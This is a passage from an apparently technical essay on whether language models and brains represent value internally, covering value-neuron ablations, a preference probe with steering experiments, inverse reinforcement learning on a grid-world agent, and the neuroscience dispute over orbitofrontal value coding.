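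Before the model writes anything, its predicted value is a modest signal of whether it will answer correctly. When a question the model went on to answer correctly was compared with one it got wrong, the first had the higher predicted value 67% of the time across four models and two benchmarks. Next-token probability scored 48%, no better than guessing, so the signal isn't simply confidence about the next word. But question length scored 62%, and for one model it beat the value neurons on both benchmarks, so much of the early signal may reflect how hard the question looks. By the end of an answer, the predicted value mostly scored above 80%.

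Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model to zero and measured the model's accuracy on mathematics problems, which was 75.2% before the ablation.

| Activations set to zero | Second layer | Third layer | Fourth layer | Fifth layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 37.0% | 13.6% | 29.4% | 1.2% |
| Random 1% | 77.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
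| Found by a next-token probe | 76.4% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 75.2% |
| Chosen by a standard pruning method | 74.8% | 48.2% | 67.0% | 73.4% |

These results show that the model needs the neurons, but the effect is too large for the proposed interpretation to explain. The current chance of success is the same whichever token comes next, so a model without an estimate of it might fail to detect a mistake but should still be able to add. The 1.2% accuracy suggests that the neurons also carry information needed for the calculation.

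Xu and colleagues argue that the neurons are specific to reward because ablating them in the second layer hardly affected factual recall. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one collection of factual questions and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. But answers to factual questions are usually short, which could also explain the small effect. If the ablation caused a fatal error in one token out of 500, 98% of ten-token answers would be free of such errors, compared with only 55% of 300-token solutions. That would lower accuracy on mathematics from 75% to about 41%, close to the observed 37%. Testing the ablation on short calculations and long factual answers would separate the effects of length and reasoning.

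The paper describes its interventions as preliminary and names further confounds, such as possible overlap between the selected neurons and unusually large activations. Ablating the largest activations in the second layer did little harm, which partly answers that concern. Adjusting the value neurons would be more informative than ablating them. If they encode the model's estimate of its chance of success, setting them to levels typical of a failing attempt should make the model go back and check its work without making its arithmetic worse.

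*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) uses a similar probe to predict the expected score from an automatic checker, and this estimate replaces a separate value model during reinforcement learning. The probe's inputs include the entropy of the model's token probabilities as well as its hidden activations, so some of the probe's accuracy may come from the model's confidence. The estimate influences the policy only because the engineers built it into the training algorithm.

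### A direction that tracks preferences

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) offer the strongest evidence so far that a language model evaluates its options. They used Mazeika and colleagues' method of fitting utilities to choices, but let the models choose which of two tasks to carry out. They then trained a linear probe to predict each task's utility from the activations at the end of a prompt that contained only that task. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. On tasks from a topic left out of training, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87.

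Such a probe might only recognize kinds of task that the model tends to prefer. To check this, the researchers kept the tasks the same but changed the model's preferences by telling it to play an evil character. They used 500 harmful tasks, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic, and compared the probe with one trained on a separate text encoder. The table shows the average score for harmful tasks minus the average score for harmless ones.

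| Character | Gemma's activations | Separate text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | −4.52 | −3.23 |
| Evil character | +1.15 | −1.01 |

Only the probe on Gemma's activations changed sign along with the preferences. The control isn't perfect, because the encoder can also respond to instructions in the prompt, and its score did change sign when a prompt told the model to lie. Still, the result is hard to explain if the probe detects only the content of the task.

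To test whether the probe's direction affects behaviour, they added it to Gemma's activations on the words of one task and subtracted it on the words of the other. As they varied the strength, the probability that Gemma chose the first task went from about 0.01 to about 0.99. Random directions of the same size had no effect. The same direction controlled choices under six other characters, including the evil one. The best layer for changing choices again differed from the layer where the probe generalized best, and was earlier in the network.

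The experiment doesn't rule out a cue. Adding the direction to a task's words might mark it as the one to do, without making it seem better. A further experiment could distinguish these by measuring how much steering is needed to reverse a choice. If steering with strength $c$ adds to an evaluated score, then

$$P(\text{choose A}) = \sigma(u_A - u_B + kc),$$

where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the fitted utilities and $k$ is a constant. The strength that makes the model indifferent is $(u_B - u_A)/k$, so doubling the gap in utility should double it. A mark that simply selects a task would work at about the same strength for every pair. Gilg and colleagues found similar effects on pairs that mixed a harmful task with a harmless one, but at full strength the steering nearly always decided the choice, which would hide any difference.

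The probe could also be measuring confidence, meaning how willing the model is to carry out a task at all. That can't explain everything, because steering also worked when the model chose between two harmless tasks, which it would normally accept. In those choices, lowering one task's score controlled the choice completely, while raising it had little effect. The researchers suggest that most harmless tasks already score near the top of the scale.

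Steering failed on Qwen, even though the probe predicted Qwen's utilities better than Gemma's. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen's architecture, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, may respond differently to steering. Until someone finds an edit that works, the probe is the only evidence for Qwen's preference direction.

### Internal values and the values in the logits

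If a policy's logits imply a value function, researchers can check whether a value signal inside the network agrees with it. This comparison is unclear for an ordinary language model, because the soft value computed from its logits includes an arbitrary constant for each text. A model tuned with a KL penalty and a reward only at the end of the answer avoids this problem. At the optimum, $\beta$ times its accumulated log-ratio to the reference model equals the change in soft value since the prompt, and researchers could train a probe to predict that change from the activations.

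Xu and colleagues come close to making this comparison. Besides value neurons, they identified "dopamine neurons", whose activity predicts how much each paragraph of a solution changes the model's chance of success. They used this signal to guide a search in which the model wrote four versions of the next paragraph and kept the highest-scoring one. They also tried other scores, including the log-ratio of the tuned model's probabilities to its base model's.

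| Score used to choose each paragraph | Average accuracy over three models |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 66.1% |
| Log-ratio to the base model | 63.5% |
| Average log-probability of the tokens | 64.2% |
| Model's own estimate that the answer is correct | 67.3% |
| Dopamine neurons | 72.3% |

The internal signal was more useful than both the log-ratio and the model's confidence in its words, so it probably contains information that they don't. But this doesn't show how often the scores agree about a particular paragraph. They could disagree because the tuned models are far from the optimum, or because the log-ratio depends on the base model's chance of success, whereas Xu and colleagues measured the tuned model's.

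In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) inferred a value function from a language model's behaviour. The model, gpt-oss-20b, reasons in text before it acts, and they had it move through a grid with a key and a locked door. They assumed that it chooses among four moves by a softmax over the values of the squares they lead to, and that these values are a linear function of its activations. They fitted this function to the model's moves, which is inverse reinforcement learning with activations as the input.

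The fitted values predicted 29.2% of new moves using activations from before the reasoning and 45.2% using activations from after it. Guessing would give about 25%. The same method predicted an optimal planner's moves substantially better, so the activations revealed more about the optimal move than about the move the model actually made. In three example failures, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

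Okcu and colleagues also intervened on both the model's written reasoning and its activations. When they transplanted reasoning text from a different decision, the model's move followed the text, but the activation edits they tried gave only limited control. In this setting, the evidence that the written reasoning causes the move is stronger than the evidence for any value decoded from the activations.

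A direct comparison would measure the internal signal, the accumulated log-ratio, the model's confidence and its success rate when it continues from there, all at the same points in the same solutions. No such study seems to have been published. If the internal signal tracked the success rate and the log-ratio did not, the network would contain a value function different from the one its probabilities imply.

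### The dispute over value in the brain

Neuroscientists have argued about the same inference for years. Economic models describe consistent choices with a single scale of value. *Representations of Value in the Brain* explains that this assumption led researchers to expect an abstract value signal somewhere in the nervous system, and that they were excited to find activity that correlates with value.

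Much of the evidence concerns the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes. According to *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, neurons there respond to odours that signal a juice, and respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. The odour is the same, so the neurons must encode more than the smell. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* describes an experiment in which activity in part of the region tracked the rate at which people traded money for views of attractive faces. We would expect this if the brain valued different goods in a common currency, though the article questions whether it does.

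In 2021 the neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued that the brain may not normally represent economic value or use it to choose. Animals may instead learn policies directly, and signals that correlate with value may reflect something else. Correlations can't settle the question, because a softmax policy's log-probabilities are its advantages divided by the temperature. A brain that stored only tendencies to act would therefore also contain signals that correlate with differences in value. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* adds that single neurons in the region often don't seem to encode value independently of other information.

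Defenders of the value theory rely on interventions. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites electrical stimulation experiments as evidence that values encoded in the orbitofrontal cortex are causally linked to choices. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) argue more specifically that the region helps compare values. If so, this answers the strongest form of the cue objection, because a cue doesn't need to be compared with anything.

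Switching the region off has given less consistent results. Inactivating its medial part did not affect economic choice. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* reports that other lesion and inactivation studies conflict, and that at least three other brain regions also represent subjective value and influence decisions when manipulated. Several regions may serve the same function, just as the maze network had more than one way of detecting cheese. That would explain why disabling one has little effect, but it also makes the value theory harder to refute.

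A better test would change what an outcome is worth and then offer a choice the animal has never practised. Suppose a monkey learns about two juices separately, drinks its fill of one, and then has to choose between them for the first time. An animal that compares values can choose the other juice immediately, while one that has learned only what to do in familiar choices has no learned response to use. Even this test wouldn't be decisive, because a policy that had learned to avoid any juice the animal was full of would also pass.
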